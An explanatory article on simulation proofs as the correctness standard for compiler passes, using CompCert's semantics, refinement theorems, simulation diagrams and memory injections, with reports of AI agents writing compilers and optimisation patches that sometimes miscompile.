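# Simulation proofs as the correctness test for compiler passes written by AI

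## What does it mean to say that a compiler pass preserves the meaning of a program?

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor executes. It does this in stages called passes, each of which takes a program in one language and returns a program in the same language or another. A mistake in a pass can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning, which compiler writers call miscompilation. A simulation proof rules this out for a given pass. It is a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, that the output program never does anything observable that the input program did not allow.

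Two compilers, CompCert and CakeML, established the form of such proofs. CompCert compiles almost all of C, and its proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq (called Coq until 2025), covers the translation from C syntax trees to assembly code. The code it produces is fast enough for real use. *The CompCert C verified compiler* (Leroy, 2020) puts that code's performance on PowerPC processors at about 90% of that of code produced by version 4 of GCC, the standard free compiler, at its first optimisation level. CakeML compiles a dialect of the functional language ML, and its proof, written in the proof assistant HOL4, extends to machine code. CakeML's developers define the meaning of a program with an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns the result, whereas CompCert's developers define it through single steps of execution.

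### Why a compiler is a chain of passes

C has nested expressions, types, structured loops and local variables without fixed addresses, while assembly language has registers, a stack and jumps. A single function that translated C directly to assembly would be very hard to write and harder to reason about, so compiler writers use intermediate languages, which are program representations that exist only inside the compiler. In CompCert, one early pass pulls side effects out of expressions, so that an assignment with two function calls on its right-hand side becomes a sequence of simple statements. Further passes remove types and simplify control flow, place local variables on the stack, and select machine instructions. Other passes stay within one language and make the program faster, for instance by computing 3 * 4 at compile time.

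Leroy counts 15 passes and 8 intermediate languages in the proved part of CompCert. *The structure of CompCert*, a page by AbsInt, which sells the compiler, gives 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages because it covers the whole path from source files to object code.

The chain also divides up the proof. CompCert's developers gave each intermediate language its own mathematical definition, proved one theorem for each pass, and composed the 15 theorems into one theorem about the compiler. A person or an AI system that adds a pass therefore only has to prove a theorem about that pass. The cleverness of a pass is a poor guide to how hard that proof will be. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) reports that many non-optimising translations that the compiler literature often treats as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct.

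### Passes written by AI agents

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a C compiler written by its own language model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents (copies of the model that edit files and run programs in a loop) produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Only tests checked the agents' work. For the kernel, Carlini compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that a failure could be traced to the files the new compiler had compiled. Late in the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functionality. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, examined the compiler in *Investigating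 an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a post on his blog Shape of Code. He found code for one standard optimisation, computing a repeated expression only once, that had no effect on the machine code in his trials. Tests that only compare program output will never reveal this fault, because it doesn't change the meaning of programs.

The benchmark PeepholeBench tests more directly whether AI-written changes to a compiler pass preserve meaning. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 19 small improvements that human developers had made to InstCombine, a pass of the compiler framework LLVM that replaces short instruction patterns with more efficient ones. They gave the original problem reports, without the human solutions, to coding agents built on four models of early 2026. They then ran the agents' patches on up to 1,000 variants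 of each task's test programs and compared the code before and after with Alive2, a tool that uses an automatic solver to check whether rewritten code still does only what the original allowed. Depending on the model, agents succeeded on 63% to 79% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, meaning that every variant came out correct and, by a static estimate, no slower than the unoptimised code. When Xu and colleagues also required the code to be no slower than what the human patch produced, the range fell to 26% to 42%. Patches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced wrong code, while those by Gemini 3 Flash did on 4 of the 19 tasks, those by GPT 5.4 on 5 and those by GPT 5.4 mini on 7. The human patches sometimes made code slower, but Xu and colleagues found no case in which they made it wrong.

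LLVM's regression tests missed many of these failures. On two tasks, Gemini 3 Flash passed all the regression tests in two runs out of three, but none of its runs passed the variants (some such failures concern speed rather than meaning). One mistake that Xu and colleagues describe shows why wrong code can pass a test. LLVM has separate instructions for comparing numbers as signed and as unsigned integers. Swapping one for the other is correct only if both numbers have the same sign, which a flag on the instruction guarantees. If a patch replaces an unsigned comparison with a signed one without checking for the flag, the answer to "is −1 less than 1?" changes from no to yes, because −1 read as an unsigned integer is the largest number there is. Programs that compare only positive numbers run as before.

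Compilers written by people have contained undetected mistakes of this kind for decades. Leroy's 2020 manual cites a team that tested C compilers on randomly generated programs for two and a half years. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found that every compiler it tested silently produced wrong code for some programs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one in which the team's tool could no longer find wrong code, after about six CPU-years of trying. This is decent evidence that proof removes errors that testing misses, though it comes from one compiler and from passes that experts wrote and proved together.

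### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for stating theorems and building proofs of them. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a script of proof commands. The software uses the script to construct a proof made of elementary logical steps, and a small component called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof. Leroy estimates that CompCert's proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper and that no mathematician would be willing to check it. The kernel does check it, and it applies the same rules whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote the script. The kernel itself has to be correct, so it belongs to the trusted base, which is everything the theorem depends on that the proof does not cover.

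A reader can therefore skip a checked proof but still has to read the statement, because the kernel cannot check whether the author stated the right thing. In *Mechanized semantics*, Leroy (2010) defines a toy language of arithmetic expressions and claims that if x is at least 0, then the expression x + 1 has a value greater than 0. If "+" is ordinary integer addition, the proof is a line of arithmetic. He then gives an alternative definition in which results wrap around to fit into 32 bits, as they do in Java. Under that definition the claim is false, because when x is 2,147,483,647, the value of x + 1 is −2,147,483,648. The claim is worded identically in both cases, so a reader has to check the definition of "+" to know which kind of addition a proof would be about.

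Theorems about compilers need the same care. In his 2009 article Leroy calls a compiler *Comp* verified if it comes with a formal proof that

∀ S, C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ S ≈ C

In words, whenever the compiler accepts a source program S and returns code C, C preserves the meaning of S. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejects every program satisfies this definition. The kernel would accept the proof even though the compiler is useless. Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to check whether a compiler handles the programs people care about. The symbol ≈ expresses the preservation of meaning, and its definition depends on what the programs S and C mean.

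### Execution as a sequence of steps

The semantics of a language is a mathematical definition of how its programs execute and what an observer can see of them. CompCert's developers write their semantics as transition systems. Each state records everything that matters at one moment of an execution, such as the code still to run and the values of the variables, and rules determine which states can follow it. *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics to Verify Loop Optimizations* (Knothe and Bringmann, 2026) notes that verified compilers widely use this style, called small-step semantics.

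In the small language of Leroy's lecture notes, a state is a pair of the remaining commands and the current values. The program that sets x to 1 and then y to x + 1 runs in three steps:

```
(x := 1; y := x + 1,   x = 0, y = 0)
→ (skip; y := x + 1,   x = 1, y = 0)
→ (y := x + 1,         x = 1, y = 0)
→ (skip,               x = 1, y = 2)
```

The command `skip` does nothing, and a program that has been reduced to `skip` has finished. An execution that can always take another step diverges, meaning it runs forever. An execution can also go wrong, which is Leroy's term for reaching an unfinished state to which no rule applies. This happens where a rule was deliberately left out of the semantics, for instance for reading a variable that has no value yet.

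These states are internal, and a compiler must be free to change them, since the compiled program keeps its data in registers and at other addresses. The compiler has to preserve the behavior that can be observed from outside the program. To record that behavior, CompCert's developers attach events to some of the steps. *Observable events, execution traces, and semantics of external calls* lists four kinds: a system call, with its name, arguments and result; a read from a volatile variable; a write to a volatile variable; and an annotation that the programmer placed in the code. (A volatile variable may stand for a hardware register, where every access can affect a device.) An event never contains a memory address, except as a reference to a named global variable. A trace is the sequence of events in an execution, and it may be infinite.

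Events do not include running time or memory use, so a pass that made every program ten times slower would still preserve meaning in this sense.

### Four kinds of behaviour

Take a C program of five lines, in which `print` is an external function that writes one number:

```c
int main(void) {
  print(1);
  print(2);
  while (1) { }
}
```

Each call to `print` is a system call and produces one event. The loop runs forever without producing any, so the trace is finite, with two events, although the execution never ends. In CompCert, a behaviour is the trace of a whole execution together with how the execution ends or fails to end. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* defines four kinds, and changing the program's fourth line is enough to produce each of them.

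| Fourth line | Trace | Behaviour | Condition on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 0;` | 1, 2 | Termination with exit code 0 | The steps lead to a final state, which carries the exit code |
| `while (1) { }` | 1, 2 | Silent divergence | From some state onwards the steps continue for ever without events |
| `while (1) print(3);` | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … | Infinite reaction | The steps continue for ever, and there is always another event after finitely many of them |
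| `return 1 / 0;` | 1, 2 | Going wrong | The steps lead to a state that is not final and has no next step |

Three of the four programs have the same trace, so the trace alone is not enough to distinguish them. Suppose a pass deletes the empty loop because it computes nothing. The output stays the same, but the program now terminates where it was meant to diverge silently. Testing is a poor way to detect this difference, because someone who watches the original program for an hour and sees nothing after the number 2 cannot tell whether it will run forever or is just slow.

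Going wrong is CompCert's version of what the C standard calls undefined behaviour. When a program divides by zero, an x86 processor raises an exception and a 64-bit ARM processor returns 0. The semantics of C specifies neither result, so the execution has no next step. A program is safe if none of its executions goes wrong.

CompCert includes a proof that every program has at least one behaviour, and many programs have several. System calls return results from outside the program, so a program that reads input has a different behaviour for each input. C also allows more than one order of evaluation in many expressions, so `print(1) + print(2)` may write 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1. The meaning of a program is the set of all these behaviours. A pass that preserves meaning cannot in general keep this set unchanged, because a compiler has to choose one order of evaluation. CompCert therefore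 requires refinement, which means that each behaviour of the compiled program must be one that the source program allows, with some extra freedom where the source program goes wrong.

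## Which relation between source and compiled behaviours should the theorem state?

Refinement is one of several relations that a theorem about a compiler could state. Leroy compares them in his 2009 article, beginning with exact equality of behaviours. He writes each as a formula in which S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and S ⇓ B means that B is one of S's behaviours.

### Five relations and two test programs

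Suppose that in the C expression `f() + g()`, `f` prints "a", `g` prints "b", and both return a number. C does not specify the order of the two calls, so the source program has two behaviours, with the traces "ab" and "ba". The compiled code has only one, which is "ab" with CompCert.

The other test program contains an error:

```c
int main(void) {
  int n = 0;
  print(1);
  int r = 10 / n;
  print(2);
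  return 0;
}
```

The source program prints 1 and then goes wrong at the division. Nothing uses `r`, so a pass that removes unused computations will delete the division. The compiled program prints 1 and 2 and terminates normally.

Compiler writers want to be free to do both. In the table, *Wrong* is the set of behaviours that go wrong, and Safe(S) means S is safe.

| Relation | Formula | `f() + g()` | Unused division |
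|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (bisimulation) | ∀B, S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B | Fails | Fails |
| Forward simulation | ∀B, S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B | Fails | Fails |
| Forward simulation for safe programs | ∀B ∉ *Wrong*, S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B | Fails | Holds |
| Backward simulation | ∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B | Holds | Fails |
| Backward simulation for safe programs | Safe(S) ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B) | Holds | Holds |

Equality and both forms of forward simulation fail on `f() + g()` because "ba" is a behaviour of the source program but not of the compiled one. Backward simulation is refinement with no exception for source programs that go wrong. It allows the compiled program to lose "ba", but it fails when the compiler deletes the division, because the source program always goes wrong and so normal termination is a new behaviour. If the requirement covers only safe source programs, the deletion is acceptable because this one is unsafe.

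Forward simulation also puts no limit on what else the compiled program may do, a defect that neither test program shows. Suppose S always prints a, while C sometimes prints a and sometimes erases a file. Forward simulation still holds, because every behaviour of S is also a behaviour of C.

Leroy also lists a much weaker relation, preservation of safety, Safe(S) ⟹ Safe(C). It has been important historically because compilers that carry type information down to the machine code can guarantee it without a proof that they preserve the program's meaning. It is far too weak to test a pass, since a pass that replaced every program with `return 0;` would satisfy it.

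### Source programs that go wrong

Backward simulation for safe programs gives no guarantee about a source program that can go wrong. Suppose a pass moves the division in the test program ahead of `print(1)`. On a processor that raises an exception for division by zero, the program now stops before it prints anything, so a programmer looking for the error will search in the wrong place. The formula in the last row of the table still holds for this pass.

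CompCert's developers therefore proved something stronger. They defined when a behaviour B of the compiled program *improves* on a behaviour B′ of the source program. CompCert's definition has two cases:

- B and B′ are the same, or
- B′ goes wrong after some trace t, and t is a prefix of the trace of B.

In the test program, B′ goes wrong after the trace "1". After printing 1, the compiled program may print 2 and terminate, run for ever, or go wrong as the source does. It may not go wrong before printing 1, because "1" is not a prefix of the empty trace. Moving the division before the first print therefore violates CompCert's theorem, but deleting it does not. If a source program goes wrong before its first event, the theorem allows any compiled behaviour, because the empty trace is a prefix of every trace.

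Improvement works in only one direction, and it is easy to state backwards. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) gives the right formula, but its explanation in words has the compiled program going wrong instead of the source program. A compiler that met that description could add crashes to correct programs.

CompCert's *Module Complements* contains the resulting theorem about the whole compiler. If CompCert accepts the C program S and returns the assembly program C, then

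∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ ∃B′, S ⇓ B′ and B improves on B′

If S is safe, B′ cannot go wrong, so B and B′ are the same and the theorem reduces to backward simulation for safe programs. The file also extends the theorem to programs whose source files CompCert compiles separately and then links. Improvement is transitive, so if each pass in a chain preserves or improves the behaviours of its input, the whole chain does too.

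### Why refinement has the right strength

Someone who has verified a program wants to know that the compiled code still meets its specification. A specification here is a set of acceptable behaviours, for instance those in which the program prints a prime number and then terminates with exit code 0. A program satisfies the specification if all its behaviours are in the set. The user has to show separately, for instance with a program proof, that the source program satisfies the specification. The compiler's theorem then has to imply that the compiled program does too.

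Refinement does this for every specification that excludes going wrong, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose S satisfies the specification. All its behaviours are acceptable, and no acceptable behaviour goes wrong, so S is safe.
2. Take any behaviour B of the compiled program. By backward simulation for safe programs, B is also a behaviour of S.
3. All behaviours of S are acceptable, so B is acceptable.

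The compiler's developers do not need to know the specification, because the one theorem they prove also covers specifications written after the proof.

A relation weaker than refinement could be enough to preserve a single specification. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7, and the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program meets the specification but does not refine the source program. A compiler that used such a relation could optimise more freely, but its proof would depend on the specification, and changing the specification could mean redoing the proof.

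No relation weaker than refinement preserves every specification that excludes going wrong. Any safe program S trivially satisfies the specification "the behaviour is one of the behaviours of S", which excludes going wrong because S is safe. If the compiler preserves all such specifications, the compiled program C must satisfy this one too, so every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S, which is the definition of refinement. In the example with 7 and 11, the specification that is not preserved is "print 7".

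The theorem needs the condition that the specification excludes going wrong. CompCert's file gives the odd but legitimate specification "the program goes wrong on an undefined behaviour". The program with the unused division satisfies this specification before compilation, but not after the pass deletes the division.

Some guarantees carry over to the compiled program even if the source program later goes wrong. If every execution of the source program begins with a certain trace, such as the events that shut down a machine, then every execution of the compiled program does too. This follows from the definition of improvement, which requires the compiled behaviour either to match a source behaviour or to start with all the events that came before the source program went wrong, and those include the shutdown. Backward simulation for safe programs would not be enough to prove this.

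Refinement does not preserve statements about the set of behaviours as a whole. For example, "the letters can appear in either order" is true of `f() + g()` in C but false of the compiled code. This statement is not a specification in the sense that CompCert's developers use, because their specifications apply to each behaviour separately.

### Proving the forward direction and turning it round

Although refinement is a statement about the behaviours of the compiled program, CompCert's developers start from the source program for most passes and prove forward simulation, the relation that failed on `f() + g()`. Leroy explains that forward simulation is generally easier to prove because the proof can follow an execution of the source program step by step. The pass translates each source construct into a known sequence of instructions, so the proof's author knows which instructions should match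 each source step. In the other direction, the author would have to start from an instruction in the middle of such a sequence and work out which source step it belongs to.

The easier proof, forward simulation, is sufficient if the compiled program C is deterministic, which for now means that it has exactly one behaviour. If forward simulation holds for such a program, every behaviour of C is a behaviour of the source program S.

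1. Let B be a behaviour of C.
2. S has at least one behaviour. Call it B′.
3. By forward simulation, B′ is also a behaviour of C.
4. C has only one behaviour, so B′ and B are the same. Hence B is a behaviour of S.

The version for safe programs works in the same way. If S is safe, B′ does not go wrong, so forward simulation for safe programs is enough for the third step.

The argument needs the second step because a source program with no behaviours would satisfy forward simulation trivially. It relies on CompCert's proof that every program has a behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will terminate, so that proof cannot compute the behaviour. Instead, it uses the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false) and an axiom that turns a proof that something exists into a particular object. The hardest case was a program that produces events for ever,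 for which the proof has to build an infinite trace.

Conversely, if the source program is deterministic, backward simulation implies forward simulation. Yallop still teaches Leroy's relations in *Verified compilation*, slides for a Cambridge course, and marks which implications require a deterministic source program and which require a deterministic compiled program.

Leroy found determinism particularly easy to prove for CompCert because its target is single-threaded assembly language. In a program with several threads, the order in which they run can vary between executions, so the argument no longer applies.

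### Programs that read input

A compiled program that reads a sensor is not deterministic in this sense, because it has a different behaviour for each value the sensor may return. In 2009 Leroy dealt with this by assuming a deterministic environment, in which the program's earlier outputs determine each input. A lemma in CompCert's *Module Smallstep* does not need this assumption. It derives a backward simulation from a forward simulation under two conditions, one on the source program and one on the compiled program.

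The compiled program has to be *determinate*. If two steps are possible from the same state, their events may differ only in the value that came from outside. If the events are identical, so are the next states. A determinate program also has at most one initial state, stops when it reaches a final state, and has only one exit code for each final state.

The source program has to be *receptive*. If it can take a step that reads the value 3, it must also be able to take a step from the same state that reads 7, or any other value the environment could supply. University of Cambridge's *Module Simulations* has the same condition, that the system "can transition on any input". Both conditions also require each step to produce at most one event.

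To see what each condition contributes, suppose a safe source program and its compiled form are in corresponding states, and the compiled program reads the value 7 from a sensor. The proof must show that the source program can take a matching step.

1. The source program is safe and has not finished, so it can take a step. Suppose that in this step it reads the value 3.
2. By forward simulation, the compiled program could also have read 3 at this point.
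3. The compiled program is determinate, so reading 3 and reading 7 are the same event except for the value.
4. The source program is receptive, so it could have read 7 as well.
5. By forward simulation again, the compiled program can match this source step by reading 7 and arriving, perhaps after some further silent steps, in a corresponding state.
6. The compiled program is determinate, so the step it actually took is the step that begins this match.

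If the source program were not receptive, the fourth step would fail, and the conclusion could be false. For example, suppose sensors return only even numbers in the source semantics, but the compiled program accepts any number. Every source behaviour is a behaviour of the compiled program, so forward simulation holds, and the compiled program can be determinate. But the compiled program also has behaviours in which it reads 7, which the source program lacks.

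The full proof must handle source steps that produce no event and source steps that correspond to several compiled steps. It therefore needs a quantity that decreases whenever one program waits for the other, so that neither can wait forever.

### Why the first pass is different

The lemma cannot be applied directly to C, because forward simulation from C to assembly is false. If it held and the assembly program were deterministic, every behaviour of the source program would have to equal the assembly program's one behaviour, but `f() + g()` has two possible behaviours. The problem arises in CompCert's first pass, which pulls side effects out of expressions, because that pass also fixes their order.

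CompCert's developers split the problem by giving C a second semantics, defined in *A deterministic evaluation strategy for C*, that fixes the evaluation order the compiler implements. A program first evaluates the parts of an expression that have effects, such as calls and assignments, from left to right and from the inside outwards. It then evaluates the rest, which has no effects. The proof for the first pass starts from this fixed-order semantics and is an ordinary forward simulation. A separate backward simulation, which involves no compilation, shows that full C permits every behaviour a safe program can have under the fixed order.

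The remaining obstacle is that the fixed-order semantics can produce two events in a single step, while the lemma allows at most one. For example, if `x` is a volatile variable, `x += 1` both reads and writes `x` in one step. CompCert's developers solved this with a general construction that splits such steps. The program produces the first event, queues the rest, and produces them one at a time before doing anything else. This is correct only if all the queued events are outputs, since an input in the queue would have to be known before it arrived. `x += 1` meets this condition because the read comes first and only the write is queued. CompCert includes a proof that the construction preserves the program's behaviours.

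The forward simulations for all the passes combine into one, from the fixed-order semantics to assembly. The lemma then converts that simulation into a backward simulation, once for the whole compiler. Finally, the backward simulation between full C and the fixed-order semantics extends the result to full C. The author of a pass in the middle of the chain therefore only has to prove a forward simulation, without repeating the argument about determinism.

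Fixing the evaluation order in the source semantics also gives a stronger theorem. If a program is safe in that order, forward and backward simulation both hold, so the source and assembly programs have exactly the same behaviours, which was too strong a requirement for C without a fixed order.

The difference matters for an expression such as `1 / x + f()`, where `x` is 0 and `f` sets `x` to 1. In full C the program may evaluate `1 / x` first and go wrong before any event, so the theorem about full C guarantees nothing about the compiled program. In CompCert's fixed order, `f` runs first, so the division is 1 / 1. If the rest of the program is safe too, the theorem about the fixed order guarantees that the compiled program computes this result.

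## How does a simulation proof for one CompCert pass work?

Forward simulation is a claim about whole executions, some of which never end, but it can be proved one step at a time. The proof first defines which states of the source program correspond to which states of the compiled program (the simulation relation). It then shows that the two programs start in corresponding states and stay in correspondence as the source program runs.

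### What the author has to prove

CompCert's file on small-step semantics collects the obligations in a record. For a source program and its compiled form, the author supplies the relation and an order on a set of values, and proves five things:

1. Every initial state of the source program corresponds to an initial state of the compiled program.
2. If two states correspond and the source state is final, the compiled state is final with the same exit code.
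3. If two states correspond and the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take zero or more steps that produce the same events and lead to a state corresponding to the new source state. If it takes none, a value in the order must decrease.
4. The order has no infinite descending chains.
5. The same function and variable names are public in both programs.

Most of the proof work goes into the third condition. Leroy and others draw it as a diagram in which S₁ and S₂ are corresponding states, t is the trace of the source step, and the star means "zero or more steps".

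```
source program      S₁ ───t───▶  S₁′
                    ~            ~
compiled program    S₂ ───t───▶* S₂′
```

The top and left sides of the diagram are given. Whoever writes the proof has to find the compiled steps along the bottom and show that the two states on the right correspond.

Suppose the source program terminates after a thousand steps. The first condition supplies the initial pair of states, applying the diagram a thousand times leads to a final source state, and the second condition guarantees that the compiled program has the same exit code. The traces are also equal, because each application of the diagram produces the same events on both sides.

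The diagram begins with a source step, so it requires nothing when the source program is stuck. This is why a pass may delete the unused division `10 / n`. When `n` is 0, the source program has no next step, so there is no step to match.

### Four forms of the diagram

The number of compiled steps that correspond to one source step depends on the pass. Leroy distinguishes four forms of the simulation diagram. Two of them use a measure, a number that must decrease whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program takes none.

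| Diagram | Compiled steps for one source step | A pass it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-step | Exactly one | Replacing `3 * 4` with `12` |
| Plus | One or more | Adding instructions that move values between registers and the stack |
| Option | One, or none if the measure decreases | Deleting instructions that do nothing |
| Star | One or more, or none if the measure decreases | Adding some instructions and deleting others |

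The star diagram is the most general of the four, and CompCert includes a proof that each of the others implies it. For instance, the plus diagram is a star diagram whose measure is always 0, because the compiled program takes at least one step for each step of the source program. Whoever writes a pass picks the simplest diagram that fits and applies the corresponding lemma.

### A pass that deletes no-ops

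A no-op is an instruction that does nothing except pass control to the next one. Leroy cites removing no-ops as a transformation for which the lock-step diagram is too strict. In the small language used here, every instruction has a number and includes the number of its successor. A state consists of the number of the next instruction and the values of the variables. The external function `read` returns a number from outside the program.

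```
Source program              Output of the pass
1: x := read(), then 2      1: x := read(), then 4
2: nop, then 3
3: nop, then 4
4: return x                 4: return x
```

The pass redirects every successor p to *dest(p)*, the first instruction, starting from p, that is not a no-op. In this program, *dest(1)* is 1, and *dest(2)*, *dest(3)* and *dest(4)* are all 4. If the no-ops starting at p loop without ever reaching another kind of instruction, the pass keeps them and *dest(p)* is p. The compiled program starts at *dest* of the source program's first instruction.

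The simulation relation has two clauses:

- A source state at instruction p corresponds to the compiled state at *dest(p)* in which all variables have the same values.
- A final source state corresponds to a final compiled state with the same exit code.

The measure of a source state is the number of no-ops before the next real instruction, or 0 if there is no such instruction. If `read` returns 7, the two programs pass through these pairs of states:

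| Source state | Compiled state | Measure | Next source step | Compiled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 1, `x` undefined | At 1, `x` undefined | 0 | Reads 7 | Reads 7 |
| At 2, `x` = 7 | At 4, `x` = 7 | 2 | No-op | None |
| At 3, `x` = 7 | At 4, `x` = 7 | 1 | No-op | None |
| At 4, `x` = 7 | At 4, `x` = 7 | 0 | Returns 7 | Returns 7 |
| Final, exit code 7 | Final, exit code 7 | 0 | – | – |

The measure rises from 0 to 2 after the first step. The option diagram allows this because the compiled program also moves on that step. The measure has to decrease only on the two steps where the compiled program does not move.

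The table follows one execution of one program, whereas the proof has to cover every program the pass may receive. It considers a source step from an arbitrary instruction p to its successor q, and there are three cases:

- **The instruction at p is real.** Then *dest(p)* is p, so the compiled program is at the same instruction with the same variable values. It takes the same step and arrives at *dest(q)*, which is where the relation places it.
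- **The instruction at p is a no-op, and a real instruction follows later.** Then *dest(p)* and *dest(q)* are equal, so the compiled program stands still and the new states correspond. One no-op fewer lies ahead, so the measure decreases by 1.
- **The instruction at p is a no-op, and no real instruction follows.** The pass kept this no-op, so both programs execute it and move to q.

The first case shows why the relation has to constrain the variables. If it only required the right instruction numbers, the proof could not guarantee that `return x` gives exit code 7 in the compiled program. A relation that is too weak makes the proof fail like this at some later step, while one that is too strong makes it fail earlier, because the proof writer cannot show that the new states satisfy it.

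### Infinite stuttering

A faulty pass might not handle loops made up entirely of no-ops. When it found no real instruction to jump to, it would make the program return 0.

```
Source program       Output of the faulty pass
1: nop, then 2       1: return 0
2: nop, then 1
```

The source program runs forever without producing an event, while the compiled program terminates with exit code 0. The pass has changed the program's behaviour, but a simulation diagram without a measure still holds if both source states correspond to the compiled state just before `return 0`. The initial states then correspond, and the condition on final states never applies because the source program never reaches one. Each source step is silent, so the compiled program can match it with zero steps, and the new source state corresponds to the same compiled state.

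Leroy calls this the infinite stuttering problem. Without a measure, the diagram still preserves the behaviour of programs that terminate, but it may not preserve the behaviour of programs that run for ever. A modified copy of CompCert's file at IRISA, a French computer science institute, defines simulations of this weaker kind. According to a comment in the file, they do not preserve diverging behaviours because they lack an order on states.

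The proof fails with a measure. If m(p) is the measure at instruction p, the step from 1 to 2 requires m(2) < m(1) and the step back requires m(1) < m(2), which can't both hold. A different relation doesn't help, because the compiled program can take only one step before it finishes. After that, every source step would have to decrease the measure, and no measure can decrease forever.

The same reasoning shows that a diagram with a measure preserves divergence. If the measure is 2, the compiled program can stay in the same state for at most two source steps before it must take a step. So if the source execution is infinite, the compiled program also takes infinitely many steps.

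Many passes can use natural numbers as measures, but CompCert allows any order without infinite descending chains. Barrière and colleagues note that each pass needs its own measure.

CompCert's file also has diagrams for the opposite case, in which one compiled step does the work of several source steps. Suppose a pass combines `t := a * b` and `x := t + c` into a single instruction. After the source program's first step, the compiled program has already computed `x` but the source program has not, so their states do not yet correspond. The "eventually" diagrams allow this if every continuation of the source program is silent for a fixed number of steps, and every continuation that completes those steps restores the relation. The number of steps left then serves as an extra measure. If the source language is determinate, it is enough to exhibit one such continuation.

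### Function calls

Real intermediate languages also have functions. In most of CompCert's back-end languages, a state represents execution inside a function, a call about to begin, or a return to the caller. All three kinds of state include the contents of memory and a call stack, which records where each suspended function will resume.

The simulation relation therefore needs a clause for each kind of state and a condition on every entry in the call stack. If we extend the deletion of no-ops to functions, a caller that would resume at instruction 2 in the source program must resume at instruction 4 in the output. When the source program calls a function, the compiled program must call the translated version of that function. Leroy proved this once, including for calls through function pointers, and the proof applies to all passes that translate programs function by function.

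### How two memories correspond

Much of the difficulty of real passes comes from memory. C programs can store a variable's address and later change the variable through it, so the relation must specify how the two programs' memories correspond. *A Verified CompCert Front-End for an Enhanced Memory Model* describes the memory model that all of CompCert's languages share, from C to assembly.

In this model, memory consists of separate blocks, and a pointer is a block together with an offset in bytes. Adding a number to a pointer changes its offset but never its block. Four basic operations allocate a block, free it, read from it and write to it. Reads and writes fail if the program lacks permission for the bytes. A new block contains only the value *undef*, which stands for uninitialised memory. Allocation never fails, because the model's memory is infinite.

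For the no-op pass, the relation can require equal memories. Other passes need one of two weaker relations, which CompCert's *Module Memory* defines.

A **memory extension** keeps the same blocks but may make them larger, and it may replace *undef* with a definite value. This would suit a pass that needs extra room in a function's stack block. For this case, CompCert includes a lemma that the extension still holds if the compiled program writes to bytes that the source program cannot read. Replacing *undef* is harmless because, in Leroy's semantics, a source program that branches on *undef* or passes it to a system call goes wrong.

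A **memory injection** allows the pass to rearrange the blocks. It is a function f that maps each source block either to a position inside a compiled block or to nothing. Suppose a C function has variables `a` and `b`, each of four bytes and each in a block of its own, A and B. A pass that places both in one stack block F can use this map:

- f(A) = (F, 0)
- f(B) = (F, 4)

If the function also has a variable `c` whose address the program never takes, the pass can move it out of memory, and f maps its block to nothing. Wherever the source program can read a mapped byte, the compiled program must have at least the same permission at the new position, and the contents must correspond. The map also applies to pointers, so if the source memory contains the address of `b`, which is offset 0 in block B, the compiled memory contains offset 4 in block F. Calls allocate new blocks, so the map has to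 grow as execution proceeds.

### Why injections must not overlap

Suppose a faulty pass places both variables at offset 0 of F, so that f(A) and f(B) are both (F, 0). At first, both variables hold 0.

| | Source block A | Source block B | Compiled cell at F, offset 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After writing 5 to `a` | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Before the write, the contents of both variables correspond, so a relation that compared only contents would hold. The compiled program then writes to the position that f gives for `a`. Afterwards, `b` is 0 in the source program but 5 in the compiled program.

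CompCert's developers exclude such maps with a separate condition. Take any two different source blocks, b₁ and b₂, with f(b₁) = (c₁, d₁) and f(b₂) = (c₂, d₂). For all offsets o₁ and o₂ where the source program still has some permission, the condition requires

c₁ ≠ c₂ or o₁ + d₁ ≠ o₂ + d₂

Two accessible source bytes from different blocks never map to the same compiled byte. The lemma that a write preserves an injection assumes this condition. Its proof uses the condition in one case, where another source block maps into the same compiled block as the one being written to.

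The condition covers only bytes the source program still has permission for. Once the source program has freed A, a pass may reuse A's cell for another variable.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. It notes that a replacement data structure can reproduce every individual operation and still fail to support the relationships that the proofs need. Its example is memory, where the proofs rely on permissions, non-overlap and the preservation of injections.

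Some passes need more than these shared relations. One is CompCert's Stacking pass, which generates the stack frames, the areas of memory where functions keep their data. *Library compcert.common.Separation*, from a copy of CompCert published by the verified operating systems project CertiKOS, contains assertions such as "block b at offset ofs contains value v". A proof can combine several of these into one assertion about separate parts of memory. According to the library's introduction, only the proof of the Stacking pass uses it.

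### Facts from program analysis

An optimising pass usually changes an instruction because of something it knows about the program. Take this example:

```
1: x := 3,      then 2
2: y := x * 4,  then 3
3: return y
```

A pass that computes constants at compile time replaces instruction 2 with `y := 12`. The relation "same instruction, same variable values" is too weak to prove this replacement correct. The source program multiplies `x` by 4 at instruction 2, and the relation allows `x` to be 5 there.

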